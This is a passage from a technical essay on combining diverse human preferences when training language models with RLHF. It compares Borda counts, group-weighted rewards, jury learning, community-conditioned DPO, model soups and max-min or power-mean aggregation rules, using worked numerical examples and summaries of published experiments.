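Tuning the policy amplifies these reversals. In the example with A at 70%, X's fitted score is 0.16 points above Y's before the paraphrase is added and 0.27 points below it afterwards. If X and Y were equally likely before tuning, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned policy produces X about 5 times as often as Y without the paraphrase, and Y about 14 times as often as X with it.

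The same happens to the original 60–40 split. If all three answers start out equally likely, tuning with $\beta = 1$ produces Y 51% of the time, X 38% and Z 11%, which still looks like a divided population. With $\beta = 0.1$, Y's share is 95%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit of this process, in which there is no drift penalty and the policy always gives the answer with the top Borda score, so it cannot reflect a lack of consensus.

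The tuned model's answers also depend on the reference policy, because tuning only multiplies the old probabilities. An answer that was very rare before tuning can have the best Borda score and still be uncommon afterwards.

### Is Borda a good rule?

Borda's main attraction is that it picks answers most people can accept. Y is the first choice of 40% of annotators and the second choice of everyone else, while X is the favourite of a majority but the worst option for everyone in community B. Avoiding the answer that 40% of people like least is a reasonable aim for a product that gives millions of people the same answer. Borda also suits the data developers have. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, of the rules that award points by rank, Borda is the only one developers can compute from pairwise shares alone, because the others need each annotator's full ranking.

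Members of community A could fairly object that they outnumber B and that most annotators prefer X to Y. The maximal lottery, another rule that Halpern and colleagues describe, would select X, because it always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

Critics also worry about blandness, because an answer can do well by being everybody's second choice, while a distinctive answer with many admirers and many detractors does badly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda as smoothing over sharp disagreement. With the panicking presenter, a slightly warm and slightly brisk reply might beat both of the original replies without being anyone's favourite. Whether that's a fault depends on the prompt. A hedged answer may be the best that one model can offer everyone on a question about abortion, but hedging makes a poem worse.

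I find the next objection harder to answer, because it applies whether one sides with majorities or with compromise.

Borda scores barely reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' rankings, so an annotator's first choice gains the same from their vote whether they desperately need it or only narrowly prefer it.

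They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time but may leave poorer students unable to afford university.

Neither majority voting nor the Borda count, which favors compromise, always fixes this. Suppose one answer is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the other 40%. A second is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 point to the remaining 10%, all of whom get nothing from the first. A third is worth 2 points to everyone. The first answer has by far the highest average value, at 6 points against 2.8 and 2, and wins both head-to-head votes 60–40, but Borda ranks the second answer first. The worst-case loss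 of average value from a voting rule is called its distortion. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more influence to strong preferences could hand control to the people with the most extreme ones.

Annotators can also gain by lying. In the original 60–40 example, suppose half of community A falsely claims to prefer Z to Y. Y's Borda score falls from 0.70 to 0.55, Z's rises only to 0.35, and X wins with 0.60. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public product might.

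The case for Borda also depends on which answers are in the pool, because Borda can pick a compromise only if the pool contains one. With two candidates, as in the Pell Grant example, Borda is the same as majority rule and gives the minority no protection.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. In pooled training, this includes the annotator's identity, passing moods and mistakes, as well as the instructions if a developer mixes data collected under different ones. The standard fit treats all of these as noise.

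That does no harm if the hidden influences scatter people's valuations of every answer in the same way, and independently for each answer, because the fitted scores then rank answers by their average value. Group differences break this condition because a community's members tend to like and dislike the same answers.

No method can fully repair the damage using only comparisons. Suppose half of one population values a new answer 3 points above the old one and the other half values it 1 point below, so the new answer is better by 1 point on average. In a second population, half value it 1 point above and half 3 points below, so it is worse by 1 point on average. Both populations split 50–50 when asked which answer they prefer, so any algorithm that uses only their choices must treat them alike.

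A pattern across several comparisons can still give a disagreement away. X wins 60% of the time against both Y and Z, even though everybody prefers Y to Z. No single score for X can produce that. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of scores instead. In one version, each answer $a$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the loss when an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is

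$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. A wide spread pulls all of an answer's predicted win rates towards 50%. This version can fit the A and B data almost exactly by giving Y and Z narrow distributions and X a very wide one, with a mean somewhat above Y's. The wide spread marks X as the contested answer, without any record of who judged what.

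To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, they compare the variation between answers' means with the total variation:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_a^2]}$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means that the answers explain most of the variation in scores, while a low value suggests that something is missing from the data. The researchers tested this measure on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At first, reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The normal-distribution version gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. A second version, which spreads probability over ten fixed score levels, gave lower values in the same order. The method therefore detected an unlabelled conflict,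 although the researchers had made it unusually stark.

They then tried using the spread to make reward models safer. They took 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. Ranking replies by the ten-level model's average scores raised this to 32%, but ranking them by the bottom 1% of each distribution lowered it to 13%. The ten-level model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. They did not tune a chat model with these scores, so the effect on a chat model's behaviour is untested.

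Ranking by the bottom of the distribution is a choice about whose judgement counts. In the A and B example, ranking by the mean puts X first, while ranking by the bottom 1% puts Y first, because it gives great weight to the people who like an answer least. Ranking by the bottom is attractive when the objectors are worried about a bank robbery, but less so when a small group dislikes any mention of its neighbours' religion. The spread also doesn't identify the objectors, so a developer who wants to give community B more influence still needs to know which judgements came from B.

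## Weighting a reward model toward a community or persona

Suppose the developer in the A and B example does know which community made each judgement, and wants to set each community's influence by hand. The developer can apply a weight to a community's votes, its scores or the parameters of a model tuned for it, and the same weight can favour different answers depending on which of these it multiplies.

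### Weighting the votes

The simplest method trains one reward model but adjusts how much each group's errors count:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r)=\sum_g w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(r),\qquad \sum_g w_g=1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average logistic loss over group $g$'s comparisons and $w_g$ is the group's weight. The developer needs a group label on every comparison, and training produces an ordinary reward model with one score per answer. Resampling has the same effect. If A supplied 900 comparisons and B supplied 100, including each of B's comparisons nine times gives the two communities equal influence. Pooled training is the special case in which each group's weight equals its share of the data.

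The weighted loss is the loss for an imaginary population in which A makes up a fraction $w$ of the annotators, so the fit still tends to rank answers by Borda score. In the example, X's Borda score is $w$ and Y's is $1-w/2$, so X comes first once A's weight passes 2/3. If the developer instead labels each pair with its weighted majority preference before training, X comes first once A's weight passes 1/2.

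### Weighting the utilities

The developer can instead fit a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group and tune the policy on the weighted average, $\sum_g w_g r_g$. The average takes account of how much each answer is worth to each group (its utility), as well as the order in which the group ranks the answers. These utilities fit the rankings in the example:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
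| Community B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

The average utility of X is $w$, and that of Y is $0.6w+(1-w) = 1-0.4w$. X now wins only if A's weight is above 5/7, about 0.71, because A's members lose little if they get Y and B's members lose a lot if they get X. With A's weight at 0.7, X beats Y on Borda score by 0.70 to 0.65 but loses on average utility by 0.70 to 0.72. Two developers who both promise community A 70% of the influence could train their models toward different answers if one uses Borda score and the other uses average utility.

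| How the developer applies the weight | X wins if A's weight is above |
|---|---|
| Weighted majority verdict on each pair | 1/2 |
| Weighted loss (Borda) | 2/3 |
| Weighted average of utilities | 5/7 |
| The same average, with B's utilities doubled | 5/6 |

The last row is a warning about units. Doubling all of B's utilities leaves B's ranking unchanged but gives B more pull in the average, much as a larger group weight would. Separately trained reward models have no natural common unit. The Bradley–Terry model does set a scale for each group, but it sets it by consistency. A community whose members answer carefully and alike ends up with larger scores than one whose members waver or click carelessly, even if both care equally about the result. (In the example everyone always follows their ranking, so no finite gap fits perfectly, and the scale depends on details such as when training stops.)

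Developers can rescale every group's scores to the same range before averaging. This assumes that all groups have the same amount at stake, which would be wrong for the admissions chatbot, where poorer students have far more to lose. Separate reward models also need enough data from each group.

### Why the average has a special status

Averaging utilities has a stronger justification than convenience. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide a population into types, each with its own reward function, and ask how one policy could serve them all. Because choices depend only on differences between scores, comparison data cannot reveal a constant added to all of one type's scores. A sensible way of combining the types should therefore rank answers the same way whatever those constants are. Shirali and colleagues prove that only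 an affine combination (a weighted sum plus a constant) does this, under weak regularity conditions and with a wide enough range of possible answers.

The A and B utilities show why. Adding 1 to all of B's utilities would not change any annotator's answer to any comparison. It raises the averages of X, Y and Z by the same amount, $1-w$, so their order stays the same. But the max-min rule, which picks the answer that is best for its worst-served group, switches from Y to X. Before the change, Y gives the worse-off community 0.6, while X and Z each give one community 0. Afterward, X gives both communities 1, while Y still gives A only 0.6. The same argument rules out Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities together.

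A developer could still use these rules by fixing a common zero, for example by measuring every group's gain over the reference policy, but the comparisons can't show whether that zero treats the groups fairly. Every weighted sum passes the theorem's test, so the theorem doesn't determine the weights or solve the problem of scale. Shirali and colleagues prefer the plain average over users because they think unequal weights need strong justification. The added constants don't change Borda's result either. The theorem doesn't cover Borda because it scores an answer by comparison with others in the pool, which is also why near-duplicates can change its winner.

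Ordinary DPO does not maximise the average either. Let $\Delta_u$ be how much more type $u$ values the second of two answers than the first. The share of people who choose the second is $\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$, but DPO would find the best policy for the average only if that share were equal to $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u])$. Suppose three quarters of users prefer the second answer by 1 point and the rest prefer the first by 5. The first is better by half a point on average, and an average gap of that size would give the second answer 38% of the vote. But $\sigma$ flattens out, so a 5-point preference counts for little more than a 3-point one, and the second answer gets 55% of the vote, which leads DPO to make it more likely.

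More information about annotators helps somewhat. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same person, even an anonymous one, allows an approximate correction to DPO. Two judgements from one person give some information about how much people differ, which a single judgement does not.

If every type judges every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the best policy exactly, given unlimited data. But it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. The reason lies in a property of $\sigma$. If the types judge independently, the odds of a unanimous vote for the second answer, against a unanimous vote for the first, are

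$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

and the sum in the exponent is the average gap multiplied by the number of types. Unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the average, but the sharper a conflict is, the rarer they are. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can use the remaining data and still reach the right policy. Using all the data requires a reward model for each type, with the extra training and storage that involves.

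### How far a few labels stretch

Reweighting cannot create information about a small group. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise average. If group $g$ has weight $w_g$ and supplied $n_g$ labels, and all labels are equally noisy, it is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_g w_g^2/n_g}$$

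With 900 labels from A, 100 from B and equal weight for each group, the 1,000 judgements the developer paid for have an effective sample size of only 360. This is because each B label, including any mistake in it, counts nine times as much as each A label. Discarding A's labels until only 100 remain would be worse, leaving an effective sample size of 200. If B had supplied only 10 labels and A 990, weighting the groups equally would leave about 40.

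The formula also implies that money for new labels is better spent on B. A hundred more labels from B would raise the effective sample from 360 to about 655, while a hundred more from A would raise it to 364. A reward model generalizes across prompts and groups, so its accuracy will not follow this formula exactly, but labels from B should still help more.

Reweighting can also narrow a gap between groups by making one of them worse off. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, showed this with 3,000 simulated health datasets. They trained classifiers to predict who had a condition, using a standard set of weights that removes the statistical link between group and diagnosis. When a minority had the condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%), the weights lowered its predicted risk. The classifier then missed an additional 6% of the minority's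 cases, or about 82 more people per 10,000 members. This accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing in the gap in missed cases between the groups. Overall accuracy barely changed.

These weights depend on the diagnosis as well as the group, and the data contain no preferences, so the figures do not apply to reward models. The argument for checking each group's accuracy separately still applies, and a later experiment with reward models shows a similar trade-off.

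### Tuning on different groups' ratings

Most tests of weighting use simulated people, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, used real ones. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers that an uncensored chat model had written to prompts about gender. They used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them higher on this scale than white participants did.

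The team then used DPO to tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's ratings at a time, which is the extreme case of group weighting because that group has all the influence. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models tuned on white and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's.

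GPT-4o-mini gave all these scores. The researchers checked it against human experts and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask each group to rate the models tuned on its own feedback. Black participants had found more of the original answers emotionally aware, so they might have been happy with replies that GPT-4o-mini scored lower. The experiment shows that the choice of raters measurably affects the tuned model, but not that any group got a model it liked better.

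How the training handled disagreement among raters mattered more than the difference between men and women. Training on every individual rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for the average rating and 0.158 for the majority rating. Training only on answers where all raters agreed lowered it by just 0.039, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so this method had far less data.

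Members of the same group disagreed too. On toxicity, agreement within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model tuned on "women's preferences" therefore still combines the preferences of women who disagree with one another.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with this by modelling individuals. It trains a model on ratings labelled with each annotator's identity and characteristics, so that the model can predict how each annotator would rate a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve seats with five reserved for members of community B. The system fills the seats with modelled annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them into one verdict.

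Gordon and colleagues built the method for classifying content, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. To score a chat model's answers, a developer could average the jurors' predicted scores:

$$r_J(x,y)=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\hat r_j(x,y)$$

where $J$ is the jury and $\hat r_j$ is the predicted score from juror $j$. Ali and colleagues credit this kind of modelling with recovering minority views that majority voting loses.

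Jury seats are easier to discuss in public than coefficients in a loss function, but they don't specify how to combine the jurors' preferences. With the A and B utilities and twelve seats, answer X needs seven jurors from A to win if the jury votes on each pair, and nine if the developer averages the predicted scores. Knowing that A has eight seats is therefore not enough to tell which answer wins.

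The jurors' ratings are also predictions. When an annotator has only a few recorded ratings, the model has to rely on data from similar people, so a juror chosen to represent a small community may reflect a stereotype more than that person's own views. And a jury cannot include a point of view that nobody in the original pool held.

### Naming the community in the prompt

A developer who does not need one answer for everyone can avoid setting weights by telling the model whom it is answering. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) does this with subreddits, the topic-based communities on Reddit. It puts the subreddit's name before every question during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the model learns $\pi(y\mid c,x)$, where $c$ is the community, instead of $\pi(y\mid x)$. The same pair of answers can then have opposite labels in r/askliberal and r/Conservative without contradiction.

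Kumar and colleagues inferred preferences from upvotes. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so they counted one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and received at least twice as many upvotes. This gave them about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on gender and sexuality, politics, finance, science and history. Slightly more than half of the pairs were about gender and sexuality.

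As a first check, they trained reward models with and without the community's name. Including the name raised accuracy at predicting the winning comment from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender, from 64.1% to 65.2% on history and from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics. On finance and science, accuracy rose by 0.3 points or less. The gains are small for a method meant to capture deep differences between communities, which suggests that most upvotes in this data were for qualities that many communities value.

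The effect on generated answers was larger. The team tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit. The version with community names beat ordinary DPO on 62% of history questions, 60% of politics questions and 55–57% of questions in the other three areas. Answers generated with a random subreddit's name beat those generated with the right name only 41% of the time on politics and 48% on finance. So the model had learned something specific about each community, more for politics than for finance.

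Human judges also favored the community model, but less strongly. Across eight subreddits, they chose its answers 46.5% of the time and ordinary DPO's 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The advantage was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results for history were mixed, although GPT-4 had found the largest gain there. Only 58% of the judges used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally, and their task was to predict its votes, not to give their own preference. They flagged 14% of the community model's answers and 19% of ordinary DPO's as gibberish or repetitive.

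Naming the community helped less when the question already revealed it. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question alone, and the community version was less likely to win when the classifier guessed correctly with more confidence. The label matters most when communities with different expectations receive similar questions.

In principle, a persona could replace the subreddit's name. Elle found that giving ready-made reward models a description of a demographic group usually made them match that group less well, but those models had not been trained on preferences labeled with such descriptions. Kumar and colleagues' model was trained on thousands of votes from many of the communities it was meant to imitate, whereas a model given a persona that appears nowhere in its preference data has no comparable examples to draw on.

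Upvotes combine the preferences of a subreddit's members, so dissenting views are lost, as minority views are in ordinary training. Kumar and colleagues warn that the method could reinforce echo chambers and exclude members whose views differ from their community's. The method also doesn't determine which community to name in the prompt when one answer has to serve several, so the developer must choose.

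### Learning from a minority specialist

Reward models tend to predict common preferences better than rare ones, even when they are given information about who the user is. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found this in three existing personalisation methods. It proposes a remedy that aims for a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one group better off and none worse off.

They first train a personalised reward model on everybody's comparisons. The majority dominates that data, so this model serves as the majority's specialist. They then continue training copies of it on minority comparisons alone, which gives a specialist for each minority group. Finally, they train a single student model to imitate whichever specialist matches the user's group. If $m_T$ is the specialist's score gap between two answers and $m_S$ is the student's, the student minimises

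$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\sigma(m_S)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the usual logistic loss, CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's predicted probability equals the specialist's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The finished model uses the user's identity and past choices but needs no group label.

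Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated populations. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users scored answers with a mixture of ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15% whose choices agreed least with those of other users. Of the 500 users in DSP, 60% wanted an academic style, 25% wanted a business style, and 5% wanted each of three minority styles. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly.

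| Reward model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised, with extra weight on minority losses | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

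The ordinary model did much worse than chance for the DSP minority, since it had mostly learned to reward styles they did not want. Personalisation brought by far the largest improvement for this group. The specialist, which gives the minority all the weight, raised the minority's accuracy sharply, but the majority's fell to about 49% on DSP. PAFO kept roughly a third of the specialist's gain over the personalised model while slightly improving the majority's accuracy.

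PAFO's lead over plain loss weighting is less certain. The Personal-LLM minority consists of 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five comparisons out of 300. The DSP result is better evidence, because extra weight lowered the majority's score by 2 points and PAFO did not. But Zhao and colleagues tried only mild weights, from 1.1 to 1.3. A weight of 1.3 raises a 15% minority's share of influence to about 19%, and equal influence would take a weight of about 5.7. They also chose the weight that hurt the majority least, so the experiment doesn't show what strong weighting would do for the minority.

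A formula generated every preference, and the researchers did not tune a chat model on the resulting scores. Real minorities are harder to identify and less consistent than a simulated user who always wants literary answers. The method also requires developers to identify the groups during training, so a developer who defines them badly will train specialists for the wrong people.

### Mixing separately tuned models

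With loss weighting, changing a group's weight means training again. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postpone the choice until training is over. They start several copies of the same fine-tuned model, tune each on a different reward, and then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

The output is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. A developer, or even a user, can change the weights $\lambda$ and compare the results without further training.

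It is surprising that this works, because a neural network's behaviour isn't a simple function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues treat it as a working hypothesis that each reward, measured on the averaged model, is at least as high as the weighted average of that reward on the separate models. They prove it only in a simplified setting, but the optimal tuned policy helps to explain why averaging could work. A policy tuned on reward $r_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raising each policy to the power $\lambda_i$ and multiplying them gives

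$$\prod_i \pi_i^{\lambda_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\lambda_i r_i\Big)$$

which is the policy that tuning on the weighted average reward would have produced. Rame and colleagues argue that averaging parameters approximates combining the models' predictions, as long as tuning has not moved the models far apart. On this reading, a soup is a cheap approximation to weighting utilities, and it inherits the problem of units. Doubling one reward's scale has the same effect on the exact solution as halving $\beta$ for that model, so it pulls harder at the same $\lambda$.

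The main language experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For summaries of news articles, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. Soups made from the two tuned models gave nearly the same set of trade-offs as models trained separately on many mixtures of the rewards. On a measure of how far each set fell short of the ideal, soups were slightly worse on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), with two training runs instead of many.

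None of these rewards represented a community. For the conversational assistant, the researchers averaged models tuned on four reward models that all judged whether an answer was adequate, so the rewards hardly conflicted. Communities with opposed rankings would be a harder test, since models tuned for them may diverge more. Averaging also requires models to share a starting point, so it can't combine models that different communities have built independently.

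### Weights that come from a formula

All these methods except conditioning on a label need someone to supply numbers. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose calculating them. Their formula is not for RLHF. It weights seven stakeholder groups, including technical experts, industry and affected communities, in a score for how badly an AI incident harms democracy. It could be used for group weights in a reward model just as easily, and it shows how much discretion a formula can contain. Group $k$ gets a score

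$$u_k=\alpha_k\log p_k+\beta_k\,\mathrm{expertise}_k+\gamma_k\,\mathrm{impact}_k$$

and its weight is $e^{u_k}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all groups. The term $p_k$ is a likelihood that measures how well the fitted severity model agrees with the group. Sahoo and Chhawacharia set $\alpha_k$ to 1 for everyone, let $\beta_k$ range from 0.5 to 1.5 and let $\gamma_k$ range from 0.8 to 2.0, with the highest values for affected communities. They give no scale for expertise or impact.

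For example, if expertise and impact are scored from 0 to 1, an affected community might score 0.2 for expertise and 1 for impact, and technical experts the reverse, with the likelihood term equal for both groups. If the community's coefficients are 0.5 for expertise and 2.0 for impact, and the experts' are 1.5 and 0.8, the community gets about 1.5 times the experts' weight. If the community's impact coefficient is instead 1.0, which is within the published range and still higher than the experts', the experts get about 1.7 times the community's weight.

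If expertise and impact are measured from 0 to 10 instead, the first set of coefficients gives the community an advantage of about 81 to 1 rather than about 1.5 to 1. Neither group has changed, but the formula exponentiates the scores, so a larger scale widens the gap. The likelihood term is also a choice. As written, it gives more weight to groups whose views the model already fits, but a developer trying to correct for neglect would want the opposite.

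Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that a single score built from many groups' views is political, but defend the formula as a way to make its trade-offs explicit and open to challenge. This is a fair argument against unwritten weights, such as those a developer sets by accident when one group supplies most of the labels. But to challenge its weight, a community would need to know the units and who scored its expertise, which the formula doesn't include.

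## Rules other than the weighted average

A weighted average lets a large gain for one group offset another group's loss. Developers can use rules that don't allow this, or stop looking for one policy that suits everyone. These rules need different data and disappoint different people, and they pick different answers even in the small A and B example. A's members get 1 from answer X, 0.6 from Y and 0 from Z, while B's members get 0, 1 and 0.7. With A back at 60% of the annotators, X averages 0.60 and Y averages 0.76, so the weighted average picks Y.

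### Serving the worst-off group

Among single answers, the max-min rule also picks Y, which leaves nobody below 0.6. But a policy can do better for the worst-served group by mixing answers. If it produces X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise, A's members expect $0.6+0.4p$ and B's members expect $1-p$. These are equal at $p=2/7$, where everyone expects $5/7$, or about 0.71. Any other mixture leaves one group with less.

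Compared with always giving Y, this mixture takes utility from the smaller community and gives it to the larger one, A, because A was worse served. Max-min protects whoever is worst off, who may or may not be a minority. Community size doesn't enter the calculation, so the result would be the same whether A made up 1% or 99% of the annotators.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the rule to language models. Their objective is

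$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

where $u$ ranges over the groups and $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model. The developer doesn't have to name the groups. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, can find them. It starts with several reward models, matches annotators to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its annotators and repeats until the groups settle. This requires a record of which judgements came from the same person, and somebody still has to choose the number of groups.

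That record matters for any rule that depends on how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first. A single comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split, because both vote 50–50. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences.

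Chakraborty and colleagues experimented with film reviews from IMDB. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A model tuned on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The team reports that max-min training outperformed existing methods with both GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. However, the conflict was mild because a review can be both short and positive. One policy could therefore satisfy both groups completely, which is impossible for A and B.

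The max-min rule can go badly wrong when a small group is hard to please. If we add a community C, with 1% of the annotators, whose members get 0.1 from X or Y and 0.2 from Z, the max-min policy produces Z about 82% of the time and X the rest. This raises C's expected utility from 0.10 to 0.18 and cuts A's from 0.71 to 0.18. C might also look badly off only because of where the developer set the zero on its utility scale.

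### Between the average and the minimum

A developer who finds max-min too extreme can give extra weight to people who are badly off without ignoring everyone else. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a family of rules with one adjustable number, $\alpha$. The combined score of an answer worth $r_1,\dots,r_N$ to $N$ people is

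$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

At $\alpha=0$, where this formula breaks down, the rule is defined as the plain average. As $\alpha$ becomes more negative, the score approaches the lowest individual value, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the highest. For the A and B example at 60–40:

| $\alpha$ | Score of X | Score of Y |
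|---|---|---|
| Towards minus infinity (the minimum) | 0 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 0 (the average) | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Towards infinity (the maximum) | 1 | 1 |

With a moderate $\alpha$, the result is much less sensitive to community C. At $\alpha=-5$ with C included, Y scores 0.65 and Z scores 0.10, so C's slight preference for Z no longer decides the outcome.

At the extreme, this rule still differs from MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' version. This rule takes the minimum score for each answer before tuning, so Y scores best and a strongly optimised policy will always produce it. MaxMin-RLHF takes the lowest of the groups' expected scores under the whole policy, so it can raise that minimum from 0.60 to 0.71 by mixing answers.

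Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. Translation independence requires that adding the same amount to everyone's reward not change the choice. Adding different amounts to different people's rewards can still change it unless $\alpha=0$, so the other rules need a common zero. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires that moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one not lower the score. This holds only when $\alpha$ is zero or negative, because positive values favour answers with a few enthusiastic supporters.

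Another version is for annotators who report probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. The method takes a power mean of everyone's figures for each answer, $\big(\sum_i P_i^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. With $\alpha=1$ this is an ordinary average, and with $\alpha=0$ it is the geometric mean. Park and colleagues prove that pooling probabilities gives the same result as pooling rewards if people's probabilities follow from their rewards under the Bradley–Terry model and their rewards share a common lower bound.

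### A test of four rules

Park and colleagues published sample outputs for several values of $\alpha$ but did not measure how well each value served different groups. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) came closer to measuring this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*. They used federated learning, in which data stays with the people or organisations that hold it and a central server receives only summaries. Each group was one country in a Pew survey of global attitudes. A small model trained on that country's answers scored the chat model's output and sent only the score to the server.

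The chat model, Google's Gemma-2B-it, had to predict how a typical group would rank the options in a multiple-choice question. The server combined the countries' scores by taking the minimum, the average or the maximum, or by an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule keeps a history of how well the model has matched each country. When the countries' current scores are similar, it takes the plain average. When they diverge, it gives country $g$ a coefficient

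$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'}e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

where $h_g$ is the historical score, and uses these coefficients in place of the single $\alpha$ in the exponent of Park and colleagues' formula. With two countries at 0.5 and 0.6, the first gets a coefficient of 0.73 and the second 0.27.

One measure awards points for each option in the correct position, with more points for higher positions. With four options, getting only the first right earns 4 points out of 10. The table shows this score for the worst-served country after training on three different rewards.

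| Reward used in training | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Points for correct positions | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Exact match of the whole ranking | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

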